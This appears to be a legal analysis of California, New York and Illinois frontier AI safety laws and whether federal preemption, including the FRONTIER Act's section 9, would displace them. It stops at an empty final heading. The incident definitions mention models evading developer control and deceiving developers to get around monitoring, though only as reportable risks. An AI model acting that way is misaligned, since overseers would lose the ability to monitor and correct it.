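# Consumer, labor and procurement aims for state frontier AI laws under federal preemption

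## State frontier AI laws and the ways federal law could displace them

State frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have such laws, which require developers to publish a document on how they manage the risk of catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. California and Illinois also bar developers from punishing certain employees who raise concerns.

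The White House would prefer a single national standard. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. If Congress took over AI safety, a state that wanted to keep the duties in its own law could try to defend them on other grounds, such as informing consumers about what they are buying, protecting workers from retaliation, or choosing the state's own suppliers. States have tried this before in areas under federal control, especially nuclear power, with mixed results. Whether a state AI law would survive, and whether it would still have the same effect, depends on what Congress writes. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no frontier AI statute.

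### What the three acts require

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated an amendment with lawmakers. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the first version. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

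Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The definitions match almost word for word. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion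 in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The central duty, which applies only to large frontier developers, is to publish a frontier AI framework describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. None of the three states sets these thresholds, so each company chooses its own. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, but it could in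 principle write a weak one and comply fully.

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The "system cards" that companies already publish with new models can meet this requirement. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments about internal use, every three months by default. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

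A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report to the state. Four kinds count:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

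Only the deception category covers a near miss. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, a period that can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. In all three states, developers have 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority, such as the police, when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three legislatures exempted incident reports from public records requests, and the state offices that receive the reports produce only anonymized annual summaries.

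Only Illinois requires an outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other two acts. Each year a large developer must hire an independent firm to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside evaluation, but the final texts do not, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

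The states split differently on whistleblower protection. California and Illinois bar frontier developers from retaliating when employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a danger or a violation. The final RAISE Act has no such section. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state acts with a federal draft from June 2026, also lists these rules only for California and Illinois.

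| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency; attorney general |
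| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership filing | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The main penalty sections cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law without risking those penalties. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on who owns the company and whom to contact, and the state can charge $1,000 for each day without one. This requirement is the closest the three acts come to a license, though neither the New York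 nor the Illinois act lists grounds for rejecting a developer.

### The aims on the books, and the codes the acts sit in

If a state later argued that its law had a purpose other than safety, a court would probably look first at what the legislature wrote when it passed the law. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, which include consumer and labor aims to a small extent. In separate findings, the California Legislature wrote of protecting consumers while drawing on industry expertise, named accountability, competition and public trust as benefits of transparency, and described whistleblower protection and public information as tools for achieving transparency.

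Safety takes up much more of the text. The legislature cited AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It called timely incident reports essential for informing public authorities of risks to public safety, and it described catastrophic risk as what the act aims to address. The New York State Senate text repeats most of these findings, including the lines on consumers and competition, with light edits, but leaves out the one on whistleblowers. Illinois legislators wrote no findings, so their purpose has to be inferred from the act's title, its duties and the legislative record.

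The placement of the acts seems more helpful to a state than the findings do. California put the framework, transparency and incident duties in its Business and Professions Code and the whistleblower rules in its Labor Code. A third part, in the Government Code, only plans a public computing cluster, so a lawyer for California could plausibly argue that SB 53 has been business and labor law from the start. New York used its General Business Law. Illinois passed "an Act concerning business" and also amended its general Whistleblower Act.

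A law's place in a state's codes reflects how the legislature organizes them and is weak evidence of why it acted. California put whistleblower protections in its Labor Code, but the chapter is titled "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), begins with an earlier bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to emergency agencies.

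### Express, conflict and field preemption

Courts sort preemption into three kinds. Heflin (2023) explains in *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power*, a Congressional Research Service report, that all three depend on what Congress intended.

Express preemption, the most direct kind, occurs when Congress states in a statute which state laws it displaces. The standard example is the federal pension and benefits law of 1974, which supersedes state laws that "relate to" an employee benefit plan. Other preemption clauses list particular subjects that states may not regulate for any reason. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the House, has a clause of this type. Congress often pairs such a clause with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the statute leaves in force. A savings clause may protect generally applicable laws, such as fraud statutes, which bind businesses or people at large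 and do not single out AI developers.

Even without a preemption clause, a federal law displaces a state law through conflict preemption if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal rule made developers keep any theft of model weights secret from everyone except federal investigators for 30 days, a developer could not follow that rule and also report the theft to New York within 72 hours, as the RAISE Act requires. The federal rule would override New York's deadline for those incidents, but the rest of the RAISE Act could stand.

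The California, New York and Illinois acts each let a developer meet state duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that the California and New York provisions cover only incident reporting, while in Illinois a qualifying federal standard must also match the act's risk assessment and audit duties. California also provided that SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which changes little because the Constitution already has that effect. The severability clauses in all three acts probably matter more. A court that struck down the incident reporting requirements, for example, would not automatically invalidate the whistleblower rules too.

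Field preemption is the broadest kind. It applies when federal regulation of an area is so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for the states. Even a state rule identical to the federal one can fall, and a provision allowing compliance through equivalent federal rules would not save it. Courts hesitate to infer field preemption in areas that states have traditionally policed, and Heflin notes that they first look for a clear and manifest purpose of Congress. Nuclear safety is the leading example of field preemption, and it is also the area where states have worked hardest to show that they were acting for reasons other than safety.

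### Nuclear power and the implied safety field

The federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under strict federal licensing. States kept their usual role in regulating the generation and sale of electricity. In 1959 Congress tried to clarify federal and state roles by adding a section to the Act. The section provided that nothing in it affected state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards."

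The Supreme Court concluded from this scheme that only the federal government regulates the radiological safety of nuclear plants. Nuclear safety is therefore an implied safety field, meaning an area of safety regulation that courts find Congress has taken over entirely, even without an express clause. States may still determine whether they need another power plant, whether it would be reliable and what it would cost. If two states passed the same restriction on a reactor, one because of radiation fears and the other because of concern about electricity bills, only the second would have a chance of keeping it.

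This is a purpose test, in which a court asks why the state acted. In a functional test, a court asks what the law does in practice, whatever aim the legislature gave. The nuclear cases use both. As Heflin summarizes them, a state law is preempted if it is grounded in radiological safety concerns or if it has a "direct and substantial" effect on safety in building and operating a plant. A law with a sincere economic motive can therefore still be preempted.

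Courts have not agreed on how closely to examine a state's motive. In *Pacific Gas and Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Court accepted the state's explanation that unsolved waste storage made reactors economically risky and declined to search for a hidden safety motive.

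Thirty years later, in *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court did examine a legislature's motives. Vermont had passed laws giving its legislature a say over whether the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant could keep running. The court read the legislative record, concluded that the stated economic reasons were a cover for safety worries, and struck the laws down.

*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) left the proper role of legislative purpose in preemption cases unclear, according to SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*. The Supreme Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining by 6 votes to 3, but no opinion won a majority. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* lists three justices for Justice Gorsuch's lead opinion, three for Justice Ginsburg's separate one and three in dissent. Gorsuch argued that judges should stick to the text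 of a law and not guess at legislators' hidden motives, as The Regulatory Review reports. Ginsburg thought the state's motive did not matter because mining lay outside the federal field. The dissenters would not have let a state use its power over mining to pursue nuclear safety.

The same state AI law might therefore survive before judges who read only its text but fail before judges who also read the committee transcripts. States also have reason not to rely too heavily on the nuclear cases, because the purpose test in those cases is based on statutory language about state "purposes" that Congress wrote in 1959. A federal AI law might contain no such language. Courts could then define the field of AI safety by what state laws do, and a state's good economic or consumer reasons would count for much less.

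### No federal AI safety field exists today

Federal law does not currently occupy the field of AI safety, and an executive order alone does not change that. Congress can occupy a field by statute or by giving an agency the power to regulate it extensively, but it has done neither for frontier AI safety. The closest it came to a broad ban on state rules was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The moratorium's failure does not prove that Congress wants state laws to stay, but it gives a court little basis for inferring that Congress intended federal law to occupy the field.

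The federal action so far has come from the executive branch. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* notes that an order of this kind does not make law or preempt state statutes by itself. The task force still has to persuade judges, and Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warned that its likely legal theories could face significant obstacles. The order can still change what states do, because litigation is expensive and a legislature may care about the broadband money.

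The later moves have the same limit. In March 2026 the White House published nonbinding recommendations for legislation. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would displace an act like Colorado's AI law to the extent that the two conflict. Even if courts accepted this theory of conflict preemption, states could still regulate AI safety where their laws don't conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado's law could have been a test case, since the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over it, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. When Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) set out this history in late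 November, it was still unclear whether a court would rule on the task force's or the commission's theories.

CSIS describes a June 2026 order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to show frontier models to the government before release, along with testing agreements between a federal center and five leading developers. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, made it illegal to run a nuclear reactor without a federal license and left detailed safety rules to a federal commission. No comparable federal requirement binds AI developers today, so a court asked to find that federal law implicitly occupies the field of AI safety would have very little to base that on.

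Congress could change this with one statute. If it created a licensing system for frontier models without a preemption clause, the nuclear cases would become the obvious guide. If the statute instead preempted state law on listed subjects, the dispute would mostly be about whether the state's duty falls within one of them.

### Relabelling and redesign

A state that wanted to justify the duties in its AI law by a different aim could either relabel the law or redesign it. Relabelling gives the law a new stated aim but keeps its duties the same. Redesign changes whom the law covers or what it requires so that it actually serves the new aim.

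Legislators could relabel the 72-hour incident report in Illinois by adding a preamble about Illinois consumers' right to reliable AI products and changing nothing else. The same handful of developers would still send confidential reports to the same emergency agency. Legislators who wanted to redesign the report would have to start from what a customer needs. The duty might then apply to any company selling AI subscriptions in Illinois, regardless of how much computing power went into the model, because a buyer has the same interest in a small company's product as in a large one's. The company would notify its customers when a security breach or a serious fault affected the version they use.

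The redesigned law would stand a better chance in court, but it would miss some of what the current one covers. The present acts cover a model that deceives its developer in the laboratory before release, when there are no customers to notify. The more a state changes its law to fit a new aim, the less the law may serve its original purpose.

The best argument for accepting a non-safety aim is that laws often serve several real interests at once. The government can use a published framework to learn about catastrophic risk, a hospital can use it to choose between two AI suppliers, and a job applicant can use it to learn what kind of company is hiring. The ban on false statements looks a lot like ordinary consumer protection against deceptive claims. The timing also helps the states, because legislators in California and New York wrote their lines about consumers and competition when there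 was no federal AI safety field to get around, which makes it hard to call those lines a pretext. In *Pacific Gas and Electric*, California's law survived even though nuclear waste clearly raised safety problems as well as economic ones.

The counterargument is that states could evade preemption. If a new preamble were enough, a state could revive any safety rule that Congress had displaced, and companies could again face many sets of duties where Congress wanted one, a burden preemption exists partly to avoid. A skeptical judge would also find support for this concern in SB 53 itself. The California Legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by saying that their release could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is sensible, but the reports are very hard to defend as consumer information because consumers never see them.

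The case that these laws have several real aims seems strong for the documents that developers publish and for the ban on false statements, but weak for the confidential reports. The case is also weaker the later a state declares those aims. A line about consumers from 2025 is decent evidence of what legislators cared about then. If a state added the same line a month after Congress took over AI safety, a court that looks at motive, as the court in Vermont's case did, would probably treat it as evidence of evasion.

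## The FRONTIER Act bill and its list of closed subjects

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a House bill that would create federal duties for frontier developers and stop states from imposing certain duties of their own. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

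The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a lot in common with the state acts. Large developers would have to publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Critical safety incidents would be reported to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill also goes further than the state acts. The very largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

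Section 9 contains the preemption clause. Trahan announced a revised bill in November that would leave stronger state laws in place, but the July text is the most careful attempt so far at narrow preemption, and a later compromise could bring it back.

### The three closed subjects

Section 9 is a listed-subject clause, and it closes three subjects to states:

- risk transparency, meaning a developer's disclosure to anyone of how it manages catastrophic risk, of its catastrophic risk test results, or of a model's characteristics, capabilities, training or deployment where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk
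- third-party auditing, meaning outside checks on a developer's catastrophic risk work, including any related requirement to get a certificate, registration or other approval in order to develop or release a model
- incident reporting, meaning a developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm

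No state or city could adopt or enforce a requirement that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers with respect to these subjects.

The main clause of section 9 applies regardless of why a state acted, whereas the Atomic Energy Act refers to state purposes. If California passed its framework duty again with a finding that consumers deserve to know how careful their AI supplier is, a court applying language like that of the Atomic Energy Act would have to take the finding into account. Under section 9, the court would only need to check whether the required document describes how a developer manages catastrophic risk. It does, so the duty would be preempted despite the finding.

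The transparency entry leaves states a small opening because it covers facts about a model's training or capabilities only where the disclosure "relates to" catastrophic risk. A biosecurity official may want to know what data went into a model, and so may a novelist who suspects that her books were used. If a state required a training data summary for the novelist's benefit, a court could reasonably find that the disclosure does not relate to catastrophic risk. The state's aim would then matter a little, as evidence of what the disclosure is about. California's training data law, AB 2013, could benefit from this opening, but a requirement to publish a frontier AI framework could not.

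The heading of the incident entry refers to frontier AI, but the text covers safety incidents involving "an AI model" and has no computing threshold. The bill's definition of an AI developer covers any entity that builds or owns a model, so a start-up with a small model that recommends drug doses would qualify. If a state required such companies to report dangerous errors to its health department, the start-up could argue that section 9 blocks the law, even though the federal bill would not require it to report anything. A court might well use the heading, and the examples about stolen weights and loss of control, to limit the entry to frontier models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

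In another respect the incident entry is narrow, because it covers only reports to government. The redesigned Illinois law imagined earlier would require a company to tell its own customers about a fault in the version they use. That notice is not a report to government, so the bill would probably not preempt the law, provided the notice did not also have to explain how the company handles catastrophic risk.

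### Whether "new" spares the existing acts

The bill does not define "new," and the word could decide whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 survive.

The word "new" could refer to obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes. The three existing acts would then stay in force, but the states could not add to them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, described the federal framework as taking precedence over "new state laws," which fits this reading, though it may only be a paraphrase of the clause. "New" could instead refer to obligations that go beyond what federal law already requires. A state could then keep a duty that matches a federal one, such as a yearly compliance audit, but not a duty that adds to it. The word might also add little to the clause, which would then cover any obligation that comes from state law alone.

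The sponsors seem to have expected the bill to preempt existing acts. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause targets. Governors had signed all three before Obernolte proposed the bill, so the summary would be wrong if the clause exempted older laws. The words "adopt or enforce" are weaker evidence that it covers them. Congress could have banned only the adoption of laws if it wanted to block only future ones, but it might also have included enforcement to deal with states that ignored the ban.

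A summary from one member's office is not law, however. Judges who distrust legislative history, as Justice Gorsuch does, would probably rely on the word "new" alone, and in ordinary English a duty that has been in force since January 2026 is not new. But the states could not rely on a presumption against preemption, because the Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it applies none when a statute has an express preemption clause. The July wording would put the existing acts at serious risk, but it would not be certain to preempt them.

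If older obligations are safe from preemption, a state could lose that protection by reenacting its law to reframe it. If California repealed SB 53 and passed it again under a consumer heading, a court could treat every duty in the replacement as new. The state would do better to leave the text alone and point to the existing consumer findings.

### What the savings clauses leave to states

Section 9 has four savings clauses that override the ban. They cover generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, regulation of how deployers and users deploy or use AI, laws that protect minors from AI harms, and rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

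Section 9 would probably displace SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, because the ban applies only to frontier developers. Since the bill protects generally applicable laws, a state could still sue under its ordinary law against deceptive business practices if a developer lied in a public safety document. Such suits would replace much of the ban, but they would help less where no customer was involved, for example if a company misled a state emergency agency in a confidential report.

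The bill protects state consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy laws from preemption only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers with respect to model development, training, evaluation or release. A state could require every business with a chatbot to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A law requiring the model's developer to publish the results of its bioweapons tests would not be protected, even if the state called it consumer protection, because it would impose an obligation about evaluation.

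A law that loses this exception is not automatically preempted, because the proviso only removes protection. A developer would still have to show that the law falls within one of the three closed subjects. For example, a state law that requires AI companies to tell subscribers when a model's training data ends arguably imposes a duty about training, so the consumer exception might not apply. But the date has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the law would probably not be preempted anyway. A court could mistakenly treat the proviso as a fourth closed subject, but Congress could easily prevent this by adding a sentence that says it is not one.

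The line between deployers and developers is a bigger problem, because the definition of a developer excludes only a company that is "solely a deployer." A firm that builds a travel assistant on someone else's model is clearly a deployer, but OpenAI and Anthropic both train models and sell access to them. When such a company makes a model available to customers, it is both deploying the model in the ordinary sense and releasing it, and a state may regulate deployment but not the developer's release. A state would have its best chance of avoiding preemption if it imposed the same duty on everyone who sells AI services and limited it to the service the customer gets.

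The exception for minors has no such proviso. A state could therefore require developers to test their models for harms to children and publish a plan, even though testing is part of development. This exception probably leaves states more room than any other in section 9. It would not preserve much of SB 53, though, because a plan about sexual content, self-harm and parental controls would contain little about stolen model weights or bioweapons.

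If "new" does cover the existing acts, section 9 would probably affect their duties as follows.

| Duty under the state acts | Closed subject | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Published frontier AI framework | Risk transparency | Falls |
| Transparency report at release | Risk transparency, for the risk assessments only | Risk parts fall; languages, uses and contact details may survive |
| Confidential summaries on internal use | Risk transparency, which covers disclosure to a state | Falls |
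| Critical safety incident reports | Incident reporting | Falls |
| Illinois's yearly outside audit | Third-party auditing | Falls |
| Ownership filings in New York and Illinois | Probably none | Probably survives |
| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably risk transparency | Probably falls, but general fraud laws remain |
| Whistleblower rules | None | Survives |

After the false statements, the ownership filings are the least certain entry. A developer would point out that the auditing entry mentions "registration." The states could answer that the entry covers only requirements related to reducing catastrophic risk, and a list of a company's owners is hard to describe as one.

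### What would replace the state duties

Preempting a state duty matters less if a federal duty does the same job, and in some respects the July bill would do it better. Under the state acts, a company can comply with a vague framework. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who works on AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, gave the example of Elon Musk's company xAI, whose SB 53 framework describes its practices only in cursory terms. Bullock was writing about an earlier draft of the bill, but the July version also includes the federal power he liked to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

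Bullock also doubts that Illinois could run a strong audit system. The companies pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by giving the companies as little trouble as possible. SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary license the organizations that check the largest developers and revoke a license if an organization lost its independence.

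States would keep a role in enforcement. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan explains that state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general brought one over the same breach of the verification rules.

Section 9 of the bill has no delayed start date, so its ban on state duties would apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year or more to publish their first federal framework and arrange their first federal audit. If Congress passed the July text and courts read "new" to include SB 53, California's framework requirement would end immediately and nothing would replace it for about a year. ARI made a similar objection about the verification market, which it expects to take years to set up, and noted that the preemption has no expiry date.

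Another gap could grow over time, because the Under Secretary could raise the computing and spending thresholds for federal coverage but not lower them. A company that fell below the raised thresholds would still be an AI developer under section 9, so states could not put the same duties back on it. Supporters could fairly answer that the bill tells the Under Secretary to set the thresholds according to which models pose catastrophic risk. Still, small models tend to become more capable for a given amount of computing, and the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds to cover them.

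### The June draft and the dispute over "model"

The July list replaced a much wider clause. In June Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model. The preemption would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call also reported that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace AB 2013 and part of a California law on content watermarking, and that the office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier acts as "federalized."

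The draft defined "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or modifying the model, and deciding whether it meets safety thresholds. It made an exception for state laws on activities at or after deployment. Commentators disagreed sharply about how much this would leave to the states.

Bullock argued that courts would apply a functional test. He found "specifically regulating" narrower than "relating to," a phrase in other federal statutes that can cover any state law with a connection to the subject. But he found it wider than "expressly regulates," the phrase in the federal law on spam email, which preempts a state law only if its text names the forbidden subject. Because "specifically regulating" has no history in the courts, Bullock looked at how judges had handled comparable clauses on energy efficiency, air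 pollution, meat inspection and trucking. In those cases, judges examined what state laws did in practice, to stop states from avoiding preemption through careful wording.

He therefore expected the draft to cover any law that mainly regulates development, or that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models. He thought this would include AB 2013 and the part of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the aim of producing child sexual abuse material. It might also include child safety laws for chatbots, if companies could realistically comply only by retraining the model.

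*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the Substack Out of Control, accused Bullock of leaving out the word "model." The June draft defined an AI model as the set of weights. An AI system is the product around it, such as a hiring tool or a customer service chatbot. A few companies train frontier models, and dozens of significant models appear each year, compared with hundreds of thousands of AI systems or more. A chatbot company can usually protect children with filters, age settings, warnings and human review, without changing the weights. Most state AI laws regulate systems, so on this reading most of them would have survived preemption.

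The Substack post makes a good point about the Texas law and similar ones, and Bullock's list of laws that would be preempted was probably too long. But the two sides disagree much less about frontier AI duties than the argument suggests. The post accepts that a functional test might apply, that courts dislike clever wording, and that state frontier safety laws regulate model development. Its defense of redesign is more useful to a state than its definition of a model. If Congress says that states may regulate deployment, a state does not evade the statute by writing a real deployment law.

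The sponsors then spent seven weeks taking comments and reworked the bill to narrow its preemption, according to the July announcement carried by Capitol Releases. The new list gives states much more certainty about laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. Bullock had written that he would consider a swap limited to frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting a very reasonable compromise. The July list comes close to that, but the revised bill also removed the three-year limit.

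But the rewrite weakened the argument about the missing word. The July bill no longer defines a model as a set of weights. It gives "AI," "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence model" whatever meaning they have in a 2020 federal law, which defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system and does not separately define a model. A developer could therefore argue that "AI model" in section 9 includes whole products. The limits on catastrophic risk would protect most product laws, but the broad wording on safety incidents would not.

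### *National Meat Association v. Harris*

Bullock's best authority for a functional reading is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2012. The federal meat inspection law bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements on how slaughterhouses operate. Federal rules let a slaughterhouse process a pig that cannot walk, as long as an inspector examines the animal and finds it fit. California had stricter rules. After an undercover video showed workers abusing sick cattle, it required slaughterhouses to kill such animals humanely at once and forbade them to turn the animals into food. It also banned the sale of the meat. (Bullock describes the case as being about inhumanely raised pigs, but the law concerned animals that could not walk.)

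California defended the sales ban separately from the rest of its law, arguing that federal law governs what happens inside a slaughterhouse and a sales ban governs what happens afterwards. The Court rejected this because the ban, in Justice Kagan's words, "functions as a command to slaughterhouses." To sell their meat, they had to handle the animals as California wanted. Otherwise, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that did not follow it.

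A state could try the same move with AI. Suppose New York lost its framework duty and then banned the sale of AI subscriptions from any developer without a published catastrophic risk framework. The ban would be a consumer law on its face, since it covers only sales to New Yorkers, but developers would still have to publish the framework or leave the market. After *National Meat*, a court would very likely treat the ban as a framework duty and strike it down under section 9.

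The case does not block every state sales rule. The Court accepted that the meat inspection law does not usually stop states from regulating a slaughterhouse's commercial sales, but California's ban failed because it existed to enforce the state's own rules on handling the animals. If New York required AI companies to refund customers after a long outage, the rule would affect developers and might lead them to build more reliable models, but it would not make them disclose, audit or report anything about catastrophic risk.

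How far *National Meat* applies also depends on the wording of the statute in question. The federal clause in that case covered a slaughterhouse's premises, facilities and operations in general. Section 9 covers only three kinds of activity, so a court applying a functional test would have to find that a state law works as a command to do one of them. The test therefore threatens state laws that merely relabel such a command, but not necessarily those whose requirements have been redesigned.

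### Whether a court would go beyond the list

A list of closed subjects suggests that states may still regulate everything else. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), a case about cigarette warnings, the Supreme Court reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that matters beyond that point stay with the states. The Court later clarified that this is only an inference.

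*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) shows how a state rule can be preempted anyway. Alexis Geier was hurt in a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag and sued under local tort law. The federal car safety statute had an express preemption clause and a savings clause that protected such lawsuits. The Court held 5–4 that neither clause prevented ordinary conflict preemption. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint while airbags came in gradually, and a duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan.

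The July list oddly leaves out the strongest kind of state AI law, a flat ban on releasing a dangerous model. Section 9 would displace New York's 72-hour incident reporting requirement. Read literally, however, it would leave in place a ban on releasing models that can help an amateur build a bioweapon, as long as the ban did not require developers to get anyone's approval, because such a ban does not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report.

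A developer would rely on *Geier* to argue that a state release ban conflicts with the bill. The bill defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce halt a model through temporary orders, with hearings and judicial review. A state ban that ignored the benefits could upset that balance. The state would reply that Congress wrote a list and left release bans off it. It could add that the section on emergency orders makes them the only route for federal officials and does not mention states. The conflict argument seems fairly strong against a flat release ban, but it would have little force against a whistleblower law or a customer notice requirement, which would not disturb the federal balance.

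Implied preemption of the whole field of AI safety seems much less likely. Congresswoman Trahan's office did use the language of field preemption in its summary, which describes section 9 as matching preemption to the functions the act "occupies." But those functions are the three on the list, and the savings clauses would make little sense if Congress had meant to preempt the whole field.

### The White House exceptions and Utah's bill

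The White House has wanted broader preemption than the July bill offers, though it has promised to spare some state powers. The executive order of December 2025 directed the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft was not to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, or data centers and other computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

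The legislative framework of March 2026 had a similar list. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They would also keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and their rules for the government's own use of AI. The law firm Lowenstein (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that could face express preemption under the framework.

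These exceptions are a useful guide to what a compromise might contain, because rules on child safety and government purchasing also appear in section 9. The White House would also spare general consumer protection laws, but that leaves little room for one written for frontier developers.

Utah's HB 286 had already failed despite having a popular aim. The bill, from a Republican legislator, would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told Utah lawmakers that it opposed the bill, which was political pressure with no legal force. Under section 9, a court would probably have preserved the requirement for a child protection plan and displaced the one for a public safety plan.

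### Congress at the end of 2026

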